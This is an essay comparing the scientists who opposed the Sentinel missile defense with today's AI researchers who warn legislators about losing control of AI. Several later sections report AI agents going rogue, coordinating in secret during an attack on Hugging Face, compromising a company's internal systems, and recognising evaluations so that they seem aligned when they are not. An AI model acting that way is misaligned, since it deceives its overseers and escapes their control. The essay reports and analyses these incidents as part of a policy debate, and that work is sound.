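Hans Bethe directed the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Richard Garwin helped develop the hydrogen bomb (Gronlund 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). Bethe had also won a Nobel Prize. He was not neutral about weapons, and said in an interview quoted in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger 2011) that he would have been happy if scientists had remained ignorant of the hydrogen bomb. But no official could plausibly claim that he and Garwin didn't understand nuclear warheads.

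The Argonne physicists were much less famous, and their field was nuclear physics, not missile defense. Some of them had been meeting over lunch for years to discuss the arms race. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, when they learned in late October 1968 that the Army was looking at sites near Chicago, they spent two weeks reading congressional hearings and other published material before calling the press. They also phoned the Army's Sentinel command in Huntsville, Alabama, with questions.

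Two weeks was enough because much of the argument followed from public numbers. At an Army briefing for local officials, someone asked how far from Chicago the base could be without losing effectiveness. Colonel William Wray refused to answer "for security reasons." The Argonne scientists told reporters afterwards that anyone could calculate the distance from the advertised range of the Spartan missile.

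AI researchers are closer to their technology than the Argonne group was to missiles. Coxon had spent years training models, and he told Axios that models recognizing they were being tested had gone from science fiction to "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." This first-hand knowledge matters because a model that can recognize a test may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

But the claim that has frightened people is about future systems, and nobody can derive it from how today's models behave. In *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (The Standard, 2026), Coxon told AFP that AI systems improving themselves could compress decades of research into months and produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. That depends on how fast the systems improve and whether researchers learn to understand them in time, and experts disagree about both. A computer scientist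 outside the companies can judge whether Coxon's forecast sounds reasonable, but can't check it the way a physics teacher could check Bethe and Garwin's point about decoys in space.

The missile scientists made forecasts too. When they warned that a defense would provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles, they were predicting how Soviet planners would behave, which physicists had no special knowledge of. But they also had a technical argument that didn't depend on this prediction, so a senator who was unsure about the arms race could still vote against Sentinel because it might not work. A legislator who doubts that AI systems will escape human control has no similar fallback, except incidents that have already happened, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

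### Seeing what the decision-makers see

Bethe had opposed ABM deployment for years as a government adviser. When he saw pressure for it growing inside the Johnson administration, he decided to prepare scientists outside the government for a public debate, and in June 1967 he lectured on the subject at the University of Wisconsin. After the administration announced Sentinel that autumn, he rewrote the lecture and got the Defense Department's permission to include material that had been classified. He and Garwin both spoke at a scientific meeting in December, where the publisher of *Scientific American* heard them and asked for the article. The Defense Department's permission made it harder for officials to dismiss their case as uninformed.

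Former officials had a similar advantage. At a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, early in 1969, the critics' panel included Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser, and George Rathjens, a former senior weapons analyst at the Defense Department. The residents couldn't check secret data, but they could see that people who had once had access to such data were unimpressed by the system.

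In Seattle, the critics got someone to look at the secret evidence while the dispute was still going on. Scientists at the University of Washington argued that Spartan's range allowed the Army to put the base farther away, and that a base in the city would make Seattle a more attractive target and expose its people to a possible accident. The Army's local spokesmen disputed this. Senator Henry Jackson, a longtime ABM supporter, then arranged a classified briefing for Edward Stern, a physicist at the university who had a security clearance. Stern reported afterward that he couldn't give details, but that the scientists' arguments were right.

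Stern was not neutral. He had written one of the reports on missile defense by University of Washington scientists that a Seattle congressman put into the *Congressional Record* in 1968. He also couldn't say which of the arguments the briefing had supported, or how strongly. Still, he was taking a risk, because the people who had briefed him could have contradicted him. *Stopping Sentinel* says that his report reassured the Seattle scientists. That may have been its main effect, since they could go on arguing from public information without worrying that some secret fact would embarrass them.

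Employees of AI companies can often see unreleased models and hear what their managers plan to do with them, without needing a senator to arrange access. But outsiders can't confirm what they report. On November 19, for example, Coxon accused Anthropic of planning to let its AI systems start improving themselves as early as the next year. He may well have been right, but he had left the company in September, and his listeners had to take his word for it.

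The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman have promised would be the closest counterpart to Stern, and under Anthropic's terms they could publish much more than he could. Stern's example suggests that even a bare verdict can be useful when the person giving it has seen the evidence and doesn't work for the builder.

### Getting the facts right

*Stopping Sentinel* attributes part of the Argonne group's success to careful preparation, which kept opponents from catching them in careless errors. The best example is a public briefing in December 1968, where General Alfred Starbird, who managed Sentinel for the Army, said, "There cannot be an accidental nuclear explosion." The physicists then quoted the government's own handbook on nuclear weapons, which said there was always a possibility of one. Their position was easier to defend than Starbird's because they claimed only that an accident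 was possible.

The scientists' titles were not enough to persuade everyone. Clarence Pontius, a local township supervisor, had seen some of them on television and complained that they "made flat statements and didn't back them up." He wanted to hear from the Army. A few days after the briefing, area newspapers quoted him making the scientists' arguments.

AI researchers have made some claims that are easier to attack. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several of his colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed, so some of the people building AI clearly do believe this, but nobody has shown how many. An opponent could make the claim look careless by citing a few prominent researchers who disagree. "Some of the people responsible for making AI safe believe this" would have been less dramatic but much harder to dispute.

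Forecasts with dates are risky in the same way. If 2027 ends without highly dangerous systems, people will quote Coxon's date against him and probably against other researchers too, even though he stated it conditionally. Rumors add to the problem. In late November, one spread among AI insiders that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had not confirmed this and that some experts thought parts of it exaggerated or mistaken. No named researcher had vouched for the rumor, but the public may not distinguish such rumors from statements researchers make under their own names.

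### Who paid the critics?

Most of the leading missile critics didn't depend on missile contracts, because the government got its scientific advice from part-time advisers. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower brought leading scientists into the White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee. Many were physicists whose wartime work had given them unusual access to policymakers. An adviser who angered the administration might lose influence but would keep his salary.

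The Argonne physicists worked at a laboratory that belonged to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and didn't depend on Sentinel either. Several of them used vacation time to campaign and spent hundreds of dollars of their own on travel and phone bills, which made it hard to claim that anyone was paying them to object.

The critics were independent of Sentinel, but not necessarily of the military. Bridger describes how student protesters attacked universities for their lucrative defense contracts and came to see the professors who advised the president as complicit in the Vietnam War. When the American Physical Society surveyed nuclear physicists in 1981, they said almost unanimously that their profession had lost prestige in the Vietnam years. The public was therefore losing some of its trust in physicists while they were persuading people about missiles, which suggests that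 general prestige wasn't the only thing that mattered.

Their independence also depended on the president's tolerance. After a few advisers publicly opposed the ABM system and a planned supersonic airliner, Nixon dismantled the advisory system. Later advisers more often had military and industrial backgrounds, and Bridger finds that administrations often expected them to approve decisions already made.

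### What AI researchers stand to gain or lose

The people who know most about frontier AI usually work for the companies that build it, which pay them partly in shares. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares, soon after a funding round that valued the company at $380 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. In November investors valued it at $1.5 trillion in its initial public offering, and it was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19.

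Employees' shares now have a public price, which can move when someone at the company says something alarming. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees will become millionaires but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Until then, they can see how a public warning affects their wealth but can't sell most of their shares beforehand.

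About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity through a company matching program, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, and the founders have pledged 80% of theirs. This makes greed a less convincing explanation of what they say. But people who plan to give a fortune to good causes still want it to be large, and may find it easy to believe that the company should keep growing.

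Reports about Coxon's shares seem to conflict because he had shares in two companies. His Anthropic shares never vested because, he told Axios, employees had to stay for six months and he left after four. The reported donation was of shares he had earned earlier at OpenAI.

On November 9, at Stanford University, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon whether his OpenAI shares hurt his credibility. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon called the shares "blood money," admitted that he liked money, and said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. When Reich called one of his answers a dodge, Coxon agreed. Within days, after people mocked him online, he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organizations, which he didn't name. OpenAI is still private and plans to list its shares in 2027, which may delay the donation.

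Coxon's OpenAI shares could also have made him look biased, since he would profit if OpenAI beat Anthropic. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he stood outside its headquarters with protesters and said it should refuse to build AI that improves itself. His pledge is a good answer to the suspicion of bias, and so is the fact that he had accused both companies from the start. Rivalry can also influence people who still work at these companies. Coxon said that Anthropic sometimes suffered from "excessive paranoia of OpenAI," which people could use to justify pushing ahead.

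Researchers who move to nonprofit safety groups don't fully escape these interests. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of such groups, gets most of its money from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Next Web, a technology news site, points out that the next large source of money is shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose systems the groups examine. If those shares fell sharply, there would be less money for outside scrutiny. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Still, a safety researcher's career may depend both on the public's worry about AI and on the wealth of the companies causing that worry. The missile critics had no comparable stake, because a professor at Cornell gained nothing when the contractor building Sentinel rose in value.

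### Are the warnings a form of advertising?

Bethe said that Sentinel wouldn't work, so nobody could have accused him of advertising it. Coxon says that the AI companies may succeed in building something immensely powerful, which is also what the companies want investors to believe. This makes AI researchers easier to suspect of advertising than the missile scientists were, even when they are equally sincere.

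Some evidence suggests that alarm doesn't hurt the companies. Anthropic had its record IPO ten weeks after Coxon said its work could kill everyone. On November 30, Amodei announced that he was delaying training of the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security, and the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. We can't tell why from one morning's share price. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the model would be. They may also have liked the company's caution, believed the rumor about encryption, or expected the regulations Amodei proposed in the same post to hold back competitors.

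If investors do reward alarm, Coxon's OpenAI shares look more like a conflict of interest than they did in September, when it seemed that a successful warning could only lose him money. But he walked away from his Anthropic shares and has since promised to give up the rest, so the advertising theory explains companies' statements much better than it explains his. His sacrifice isn't evidence of other researchers' motives. Axios notes that others who resigned over safety had worked for years first and presumably kept their shares.

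Coxon himself makes a version of the charge. He said at Stanford that the companies pay "lip service to slowing down" so that worried employees won't leave en masse, which would mean the executives' warnings are aimed more at their own staff than at customers. This is his interpretation of their motives, but one way to check those motives is to see what executives do when slowing down would be against their interests.

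### When the chief executive agrees

Amodei largely agreed with Coxon, although companies usually dispute a departing critic's claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found the resignation more striking because Anthropic had made responsibility part of its identity and Amodei had already called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems.

Coxon's warning is more believable, and he is harder to dismiss as a crank, because the head of the company he left says something similar. The missile campaign had a comparable ally in McNamara, whose doubts about Sentinel carried weight because he had a strong incentive to make the system sound better than it was.

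Officials can also reduce pressure from critics by agreeing with them. A week after Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, Defense Secretary Laird told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Sentinel had been "potentially provocative" and a step toward escalating the arms race. Critics had been saying this for more than a year, but Laird said it to recommend Safeguard, which used almost the same technology. By accepting their complaint about the old system, he could present the new one as the solution.

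Some safety researchers suspect Amodei of doing something similar. Nolan reports that several prominent ones have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some argue it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Shortly before the IPO, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. In his November 30 post, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days, while Coxon wants it to refuse this kind of work entirely.

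A legislator can cite Amodei's words, as Sentinel's opponents cited McNamara's, as an admission from the person in charge that the danger is real. They can do so without accepting his remedy, and the obvious question to ask Amodei at a hearing is why his own company's waiting period is only 14 days.

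## What did testimony and published argument change?

Scientists who opposed the missiles gave Congress a way to check the Pentagon's claims. In 1969 and 1970, defense officials claimed more than once that independent experts had endorsed Safeguard, and senators learned otherwise by inviting those experts to testify. It is less certain that this changed many votes. AI researchers have also testified to legislators, but they have mostly warned about systems that nobody has built yet, which gives legislators much less to check.

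### How the argument got into print

In January 1962 Hans Bethe said publicly that he thought trying to develop an effective antimissile missile was hopeless. He was speaking about missile defense in general, and he had little reason to campaign because President Kennedy's science advisers had already persuaded Kennedy not to deploy a system.

By the summer of 1967 Bethe expected to lose that argument inside the government. In July, a month after his lecture in Wisconsin, he spoke in Seattle at the invitation of Newell Mack, a graduate student in biophysics at the University of Washington. Mack's group asked him to help compile an anthology of writing for and against missile defense. Bethe agreed because he thought that 1968 might be the year of decision and that it was "essential that the public be informed." The Johnson administration announced Sentinel that September, so the group dropped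 the anthology and began briefing Seattle's mayor.

The announcement gave Bethe something specific to criticize, and *Scientific American* published his article with Richard Garwin in March 1968. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, the article probably did more than any other document to turn scientists against the system. Many of those scientists then explained the argument to people who would not have read it. The Council for a Livable World, a political fund that the physicist Leo Szilard started in 1962, organized symposiums for senators and their aides, and the Federation of American Scientists, a lobbying and education group, adopted position papers against the system.

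### Why Sentinel would be easy to defeat

Bethe and Garwin argued that an attacker could defeat Sentinel with tactics and equipment that cost much less than the system itself. The attacker could use decoys, blind or destroy the radars, or send more warheads than the defense could handle, so their argument didn't depend on showing that the American interceptors would miss.

Spartan could partly counter decoys. Its large nuclear warhead was designed to destroy incoming warheads mainly with X-rays, which travel a long way without air to absorb them, so a single Spartan could destroy several objects flying close together. An attacker could get around this by spreading out a cloud of balloons, and could hide the real warhead inside one.

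Supporters of Sentinel replied that China's first long-range missiles would be too crude to carry decoys. Bethe thought this was wishful, because the Chinese hadn't built those missiles yet and could design them with Sentinel in mind. *Time* quoted him in 1969 as saying that China's deployment "will probably be determined by our ABM system." His forecast followed from what the United States had already published about Sentinel's design.

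A nuclear explosion can also blind a radar. When a warhead explodes high in the atmosphere, its radiation knocks electrons loose from the air, and these electrons absorb and bend radar waves. For some minutes the radar can't detect what is behind that patch of sky. An attacker could explode one warhead early and send others in behind it, and the defender's own interceptors could cause the same problem. A second radar some distance away might detect warheads behind the patch. Spinardi found that the Army wanted two missile-guiding radars at every Safeguard site, partly for this reason, but that its request was turned down.

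Because a site had only one such radar, it was also easy to disable. Sentinel's designers had accepted this because they expected only a few Chinese warheads. Safeguard used the same radars against the Soviet Union, which had many warheads to aim at them. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) warned the White House that the radars were "extremely vulnerable" and that losing certain ones would leave many of the Minuteman missiles undefended.

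The Pentagon's own numbers show why attacking was cheaper than defending. In late 1969 its planners wanted four Safeguard sites at Minuteman fields, with a total of 120 Spartan and 264 Sprint interceptors. If every interceptor destroyed one warhead, the four sites could stop 384; the planners estimated 300 to 400.

An attacker could cancel out the whole defense by adding about 384 warheads, or 128 missiles carrying three each. Fewer would be enough if balloons drew off all the Spartans, leaving only the 264 Sprints. A single warhead that reached a site's guiding radar would also make that site's remaining interceptors useless. To restore the balance, the United States would have had to build more interceptors and radars, and the Soviets could have responded by adding more warheads. The planners conceded that about 2,000 arriving warheads would overwhelm the four sites.

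These calculations left a lot out. The sites didn't have to protect every silo or stop every warhead, and nobody could test the system against a real attack. Jerome Wiesner, a leading critic, admitted to *Time* that for lack of data "we just pick some numbers that seem rational." But the case against Sentinel didn't depend much on exact numbers, because Spartan's accuracy hardly mattered if the defenders couldn't tell a warhead from a balloon.

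### The Senate invites the critics

Until 1969, Congress heard about weapons mostly from the people who wanted to build them. The Senate Armed Services Committee called no opposing witnesses at its 1968 hearings on missile defense. J. William Fulbright, the Arkansas Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, responded by setting up a special subcommittee under Albert Gore of Tennessee. *Invoking the Experts*, a chapter from the same book as *Stopping Sentinel*, follows the subcommittee's hearings closely.

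In March 1969, before Nixon announced his decision, Bethe testified along with Herbert York, the Pentagon's first director of research and engineering, and two former presidential science advisers, James Killian and George Kistiakowsky. They argued that the system would be easy to penetrate and could start another arms race. As the debate went on, the opponents talked more about the technical problems, apparently hoping to win over members of Congress who didn't share their views on the Soviet Union.

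On March 21 Fulbright told Defense Secretary Melvin Laird that nearly every witness from outside the Pentagon had said the system was not much good. Laird told him to listen to other scientists. Fulbright asked whether any of them didn't work for the Pentagon or its contractors, and Laird offered to send a list.

The list had eight names, and Gore invited four of them. Detlev Bronk, who had led the National Academy of Sciences, asked to be excused because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified." The other three supported deployment, but none tried to answer the technical objections. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Eugene Wigner saw Safeguard as a first step toward a heavy defense of American cities, which Nixon had just ruled out. Gordon MacDonald, a member of PSAC, wanted only a very limited deployment while engineers developed something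 better. Gore told MacDonald that his conclusion was very similar to that of Donald Hornig, another former science adviser, who had just testified against the system.

The White House was also having trouble finding supporters. On April 14 Henry Kissinger sent Nixon's congressional liaison a memo titled "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM," which named more scientists who "probably favor the ABM."

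David Packard, Laird's deputy, had directed the review that produced Safeguard. He told the subcommittee on March 26 that he had talked to some scientists with no connection to the Pentagon, and named Wolfgang Panofsky, the director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Two days later Panofsky told the subcommittee that he and Packard had run into each other at an airport and talked for about half an hour. Panofsky had played no part in the review and thought the decision was unwise on engineering, economic and arms-control grounds.

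Packard also sent Fulbright a list of experts, including PSAC, whom John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, had supposedly consulted. Fulbright followed up with written questions and learned that Foster had consulted PSAC three days after Nixon announced the decision.

### The O'Neill committee

Officials had been using scientists' names this way since Sentinel began. In his San Francisco speech, Robert McNamara listed seven current and former government scientists who had all recommended against a heavy defense aimed at the Soviet Union. He didn't mention that six of them, all but Foster, had also opposed the thin system he was announcing.

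Foster did something similar in June 1970, when the administration wanted money to expand Safeguard. Fulbright reminded him that every former presidential science adviser opposed the expansion. Foster replied that he had asked a group of scientists to review the program before Laird made his recommendation to the president. He said he had deliberately included opponents, who were in the majority, and had told everyone to put politics aside. According to Foster, the group reported that "this equipment will do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do."

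The senators asked who these scientists were and whether they could see the report. Foster couldn't remember all the names, but he did remember Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, two physicists who had each chaired PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. The Pentagon said the report was confidential. The scientists were known as the O'Neill committee, after their chairman, Lawrence O'Neill, who ran a research institute that did missile defense work for the government.

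Both men wrote to Gore. Goldberger said the committee had not endorsed the Pentagon's case for expansion. Drell wrote that Foster had credited them with "recommendations that in fact we did not make." Gore invited them to testify, and on June 29 Goldberger called the deployment "spherically senseless," meaning it made no sense from any direction. When Clifford Case, a New Jersey Republican, asked Drell whether he opposed Safeguard because he thought little of Soviet capabilities, Drell said no, it was "merely a contempt for the capability of Safeguard."

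The Pentagon released the report on July 24. The committee had concluded that Minuteman could be defended more cost-effectively than with the system the administration wanted to build, and it had not reached a consensus about defending the population against China. Fulbright complained of a "missile credibility gap."

Foster's claim had some basis. He had asked the scientists only whether this equipment would do the Pentagon's job, and their report did not say that it would fail completely. He could probably have defended a more careful statement, but he had cited advice that the senators weren't allowed to read, and he had apparently not expected the advisers to contradict him. The senators could see the problem without understanding radar by comparing what Foster said with what Drell and Goldberger said, and eventually with the report.

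### Did the hearings change any votes?

The administration gained Senate votes during the five months of hearings and debate in 1969, which counts against the view that the testimony was decisive. In March, Nixon's liaison estimated that 42 senators would support a modified system. By August, 50 did, and the vice president broke the tie. Nixon credited his own television speech and his lobbying of individual senators. The testimony may have kept him from winning over more of them.

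The results in 1970 were more favorable to the critics, though they didn't closely match the testimony. The Senate approved the two new Minuteman sites, in Missouri and Wyoming, and refused the four meant to protect the population, including one at Washington.

Much of Drell's testimony was against the Minuteman mission, which the Senate went on to fund. The refusal to fund the defense against China fits the older argument about decoys and the arms race better. Goldberger also gave senators a simple reason to doubt that defense when he pointed out that the Chinese could get around it by attacking Hawaii or by using aircraft and ships. Laurence Lynn, Kissinger's aide, had already noticed that this part of the program was the least popular with Congress. He wrote that the arguments for it were "subtle and easily misstated," while critics would say it gave the public almost no protection against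 a determined attack.

The hearings had a clearer effect on how the administration prepared its case. In early 1970 Lynn warned that officials could no longer describe the deployment as research and let each listener believe in whichever purpose he preferred. They were now asking for a particular system with a particular purpose and would have to defend it as such. Kissinger told Nixon that the administration had taken the opposition by surprise the year before, but "this year they will be well prepared."

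### AI researchers before legislators

In September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony from Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and three former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, said that for long periods hundreds of its engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. His claim was about past events and could have been checked against the company's records.

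Two years later, senators wanted to know about the attack on Hugging Face, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for September 16, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack. They were to have one hour, and nobody from the AI companies was scheduled to speak.

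Senators can ask franker questions in private, but those sessions leave no public record. Fulbright could catch Packard because Packard had named Panofsky in an open hearing, where Panofsky could learn of it and respond. If an expert or official exaggerates in private, the people who know better may never hear of it.

On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo testified publicly before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI for OpenAI, and he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo 2026) gives the text of his opening statement.

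Kokotajlo mainly warned that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by having AI systems do the research, and he put the chance that this research would be automated by the end of 2028 at about 50%. The companies would then be running groups of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the group of about a thousand that had attacked Hugging Face. He compared the humans to a board of directors overseeing a company made up entirely of AIs. They would have to rely on the AIs' own explanations of what was happening.

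Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI had already had several groups of agents go rogue, including at least one that seriously compromised the company's internal systems. OpenAI had allowed METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate only one of these incidents and had given it six days on the premises. Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency, and he wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research to something like 10%. He said recent estimates put that share at about half.

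### The New York hearing

On October 5 the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills, heard from both former employees and the companies. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that Jacob Coxon testified voluntarily and that the council used its rarely used subpoena power to call Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June.

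Coxon said he thought that, on the current path, humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, which could end in human extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three." Coxon also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. He described his work in his last months at Anthropic as an attempt to automate himself.

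Turner described trying to stop Google from signing a contract with the Pentagon. He had sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives who, according to Turner, had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. His account was about military use, not loss of control, but the council could check it because he gave names, a document and a sequence of events, and Google had a representative at the hearing.

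Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company's representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario." KSAT reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that she didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable," she said. She also said companies should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best." Dwyer replied, "What matters is the commitment to safety."

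Dwyer had a point about the number. There is no agreed way to calculate it, and if 1% is already too much, a more precise estimate wouldn't change what a company ought to do. But her answer created a problem for OpenAI, because if a 1% chance is unacceptable and she didn't know the chance, she couldn't say that what OpenAI was doing was acceptable.

The standard she set was the more useful part of her answer. A legislator can ask to see the extremely strong case for a particular model, much as Gore's subcommittee asked to see the O'Neill report, but no councilmember could have checked a percentage from Dwyer, Coxon or Turner. Seven weeks later, the anonymous employees who spoke to Axios said that some unreleased models were sometimes impossible to contain in tests. If that is true of OpenAI's models, the company's case for them would be the document for legislators to request.

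### Criticizing a design and forecasting a technology

Bethe and Garwin could criticize Sentinel before anyone had built it because the Army had decided what it would be. They knew roughly how far Spartan could fly, that it would intercept in space, and that the system relied on large radars. They could draw conclusions from those facts, and other physicists could check their reasoning.

Coxon and Kokotajlo have no comparable design to examine when they talk about superintelligence. Nobody knows what such a system would look like, how its developers would train it, or what safeguards they would use. Forecasters can cite trends and the companies' stated plans, but someone who expects progress to slow can draw a different conclusion from the same evidence.

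Several of Kokotajlo's claims, including some about failed controls, are much closer to the claims made about missiles. He told the council that the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations," the tests that are supposed to show whether a model does what people intend. They coordinated in secret anyway, and OpenAI took days to find out. If this is accurate, the tests failed to predict what the agents would do, and that conclusion requires no forecast.

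The tests of Safeguard had the same problem. Its missiles, warheads and radars performed well individually, but Spinardi found that few people thought the tests reproduced the conditions of a large nuclear attack. An official could truthfully report good results for a system that could still fail in a real attack.

Kokotajlo's point about testing also resembles the argument about decoys. He said that AI models increasingly recognize when they are being evaluated, so their behavior in a test will soon give almost no evidence of how they would behave in a new situation. A safe model and a dangerous one that recognizes the test could produce the same results, just as a balloon and a warhead in space look the same to radar. Companies use such tests today, and researchers can check his criticism by measuring how often models recognize evaluations and whether they then behave differently.

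The comparison is imperfect because any physicist could work out that a balloon and a warhead travel together in a vacuum, whatever the Army said, but measuring how often an unreleased model recognizes a test requires access to the model. Kokotajlo also said that the problem would "soon" be nearly total, so part of his claim is still a forecast.

Documented failures also don't prove that humanity is likely to lose control of AI. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can work around their instructions and that their developers can be slow to notice, but it doesn't show that a future system would escape permanently or kill anyone. A legislator could accept everything in the incident reports, conclude that companies need better security and monitoring, and still reasonably doubt that loss of control is likely.

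### Would this kind of evidence come too late?

Kokotajlo replies that the evidence may disappear just as the danger grows. He told the senators he feared something like the Hugging Face attack could happen again in a year or two with far more capable systems, and that "we may not notice until it is too late." Besides the problem of models recognizing tests, he said, it is getting harder to tell what models are thinking from their written reasoning. As models get better at hacking, they may also be able to cover up what they have done. He quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who expects models to seem aligned increasingly often "even when they are not."

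If he is right, a legislator who waits for a worse incident before acting could be waiting for something that the AI systems would hide. The first clear evidence might be a loss of control that nobody can reverse. The missile critics never faced this problem, because the Spartan missile could not learn to look better in tests than it was.

A skeptic can fairly object that this argument is hard to disprove. If models misbehave less often over the next two years, Kokotajlo could say they had become better at hiding it, and the companies could say they had become safer. The decline alone would not show who was right. But he also made predictions that people can check in the meantime. He said models' written reasoning would become less useful for monitoring them, and in November the employees who spoke to Axios said the most advanced models were showing less of it. Those employees were anonymous,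 so this is weak support, but the companies could publish measurements that would settle the question.

He also offered a way to judge the companies' promises to slow down. If they kept those promises, he said, the trends in their progress toward automating AI research would bend downward.

The history of Sentinel suggests that legislators can act before a disaster without having to trust forecasts. Congress turned against the system when no Sentinel site was operating and nobody had attacked the United States with missiles. The critics needed only a plan specific enough to criticize. AI companies have said they intend to automate their research, but they have said much less about how people would check the results or what would make the companies stop.

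Where AI companies have given details, a critic can do what Bethe and Garwin did. For example, a senator could ask what Anthropic's evaluators expect to find during its 14-day waiting period, given that METR had six days at OpenAI to investigate a single past incident.

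## How did suburban residents become allies, and could opposition to data centers do the same for AI researchers?

Suburban residents turned against Sentinel because the Army planned to put nuclear warheads near their homes and physicists explained what that meant. Members of Congress could then oppose a site without opposing missile defense, so even supporters of the system helped stop it. Many Americans now object in a similar way to the data centers that train and run AI models. But most of their complaints differ from AI researchers' concerns, and a company could settle many of the complaints without changing the AI it develops.

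### Seattle

Seattle's dispute grew out of the city's long-standing plan to turn Fort Lawton, an old Army base in a heavily populated neighborhood, into a park. In April 1967 the Army halted the transfer of the land, and that November it became clear that the Army wanted the fort for Sentinel. The mayor and residents who cared about the environment were the first to object. *Stopping Sentinel* describes the University of Washington scientists as essential helpers in a campaign that the mayor's office led.

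Newell Mack, the graduate student who had brought Hans Bethe to Seattle, was worried about the park and also about the Army's plan to put short-range Sprint missiles five miles from the city center, which he thought looked like the start of a heavy defense against the Soviet Union. He wrote to newspapers and officials in other cities to ask where their bases would go. By early summer 1968 he could tell his congressman that at least seven of the first ten sites were very close to population centers.

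By autumn the coalition against the Fort Lawton site included the local Audubon Society and the Junior Chamber of Commerce. Senator Henry Jackson, who had supported missile defense for years, conceded that the Army could perhaps find another site. In December, he helped the coalition persuade the Army to move the base to Bainbridge Island, a fashionable residential area across Puget Sound.

Residents of Bainbridge Island also opposed having a Sentinel site there, and their congressman, Thomas Pelly, was another supporter of the system. In January 1969 he told a House subcommittee that he opposed only the location. About 8,800 people lived on the island, and a petition against the site had more than 3,000 names. Pelly complained about the price of the land and the lost property taxes. He also raised concerns about the water supply, because the Army had told people near Boston that a Sentinel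 site needed 300 gallons a minute, or 432,000 gallons a day, mostly for cooling. The island's water table had been falling for years.

The county commissioners wanted the base, as long as the Army put it somewhere else in the county. Pelly suggested two airfields and a Navy ammunition depot. General Alfred Starbird replied that those sites would protect fewer people against a sophisticated attack.

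### Chicago

John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne, learned about the Chicago base in late October 1968 from his community newspaper. An Army officer had told the paper that residents would have no problem with excessive noise. Erskine took the news to his colleagues' lunch group. Some of them didn't object to a thin missile defense, but none saw any reason to put nuclear warheads in a metropolitan area, and they all thought the people of Chicago should have a say.

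After two weeks of preparation, Erskine and David Inglis, who led the lunch group, called friends in the press and television. On November 15 Chicagoans saw two-inch headlines about "A-Missile Sites in Western Suburbs." The story came from the physicists rather than an Army press release, so it wasn't written to calm people down. That evening, people kept calling Erskine at home to ask how they could help.

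The scientists gave more than a dozen television interviews over the next few weeks, handed out a position paper and an information packet, and helped arrange public meetings. One possible missile site was the town dump in Westchester, a suburb west of the city. "We'd rather have the dump," said a woman collecting signatures against the base, explaining that the town would eventually turn the dump into a golf course, while the missiles would stay.

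The Westchester village board invited the Army to a special meeting on December 3. The Army declined, saying information about the sites was classified. Erskine and another Argonne physicist, John Schiffer, attended. At the end, all but about 25 of the nearly 400 people there opposed the site in a show of hands, and the board unanimously agreed. The same day, after hearing the physicist George Stanford describe what an accidental explosion would do, the executive committee of the DuPage County Board opposed missile sites anywhere in the Chicago area.

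On December 12 the Army announced that it would instead use an abandoned missile base near Libertyville, north of the city. Libertyville was more conservative, and its mayor thought it wiser to trust the military professionals than to learn enough to make an independent decision. This time the Army sent its most senior people, Starbird and John Foster, who flew in from Washington for a public briefing on December 19.

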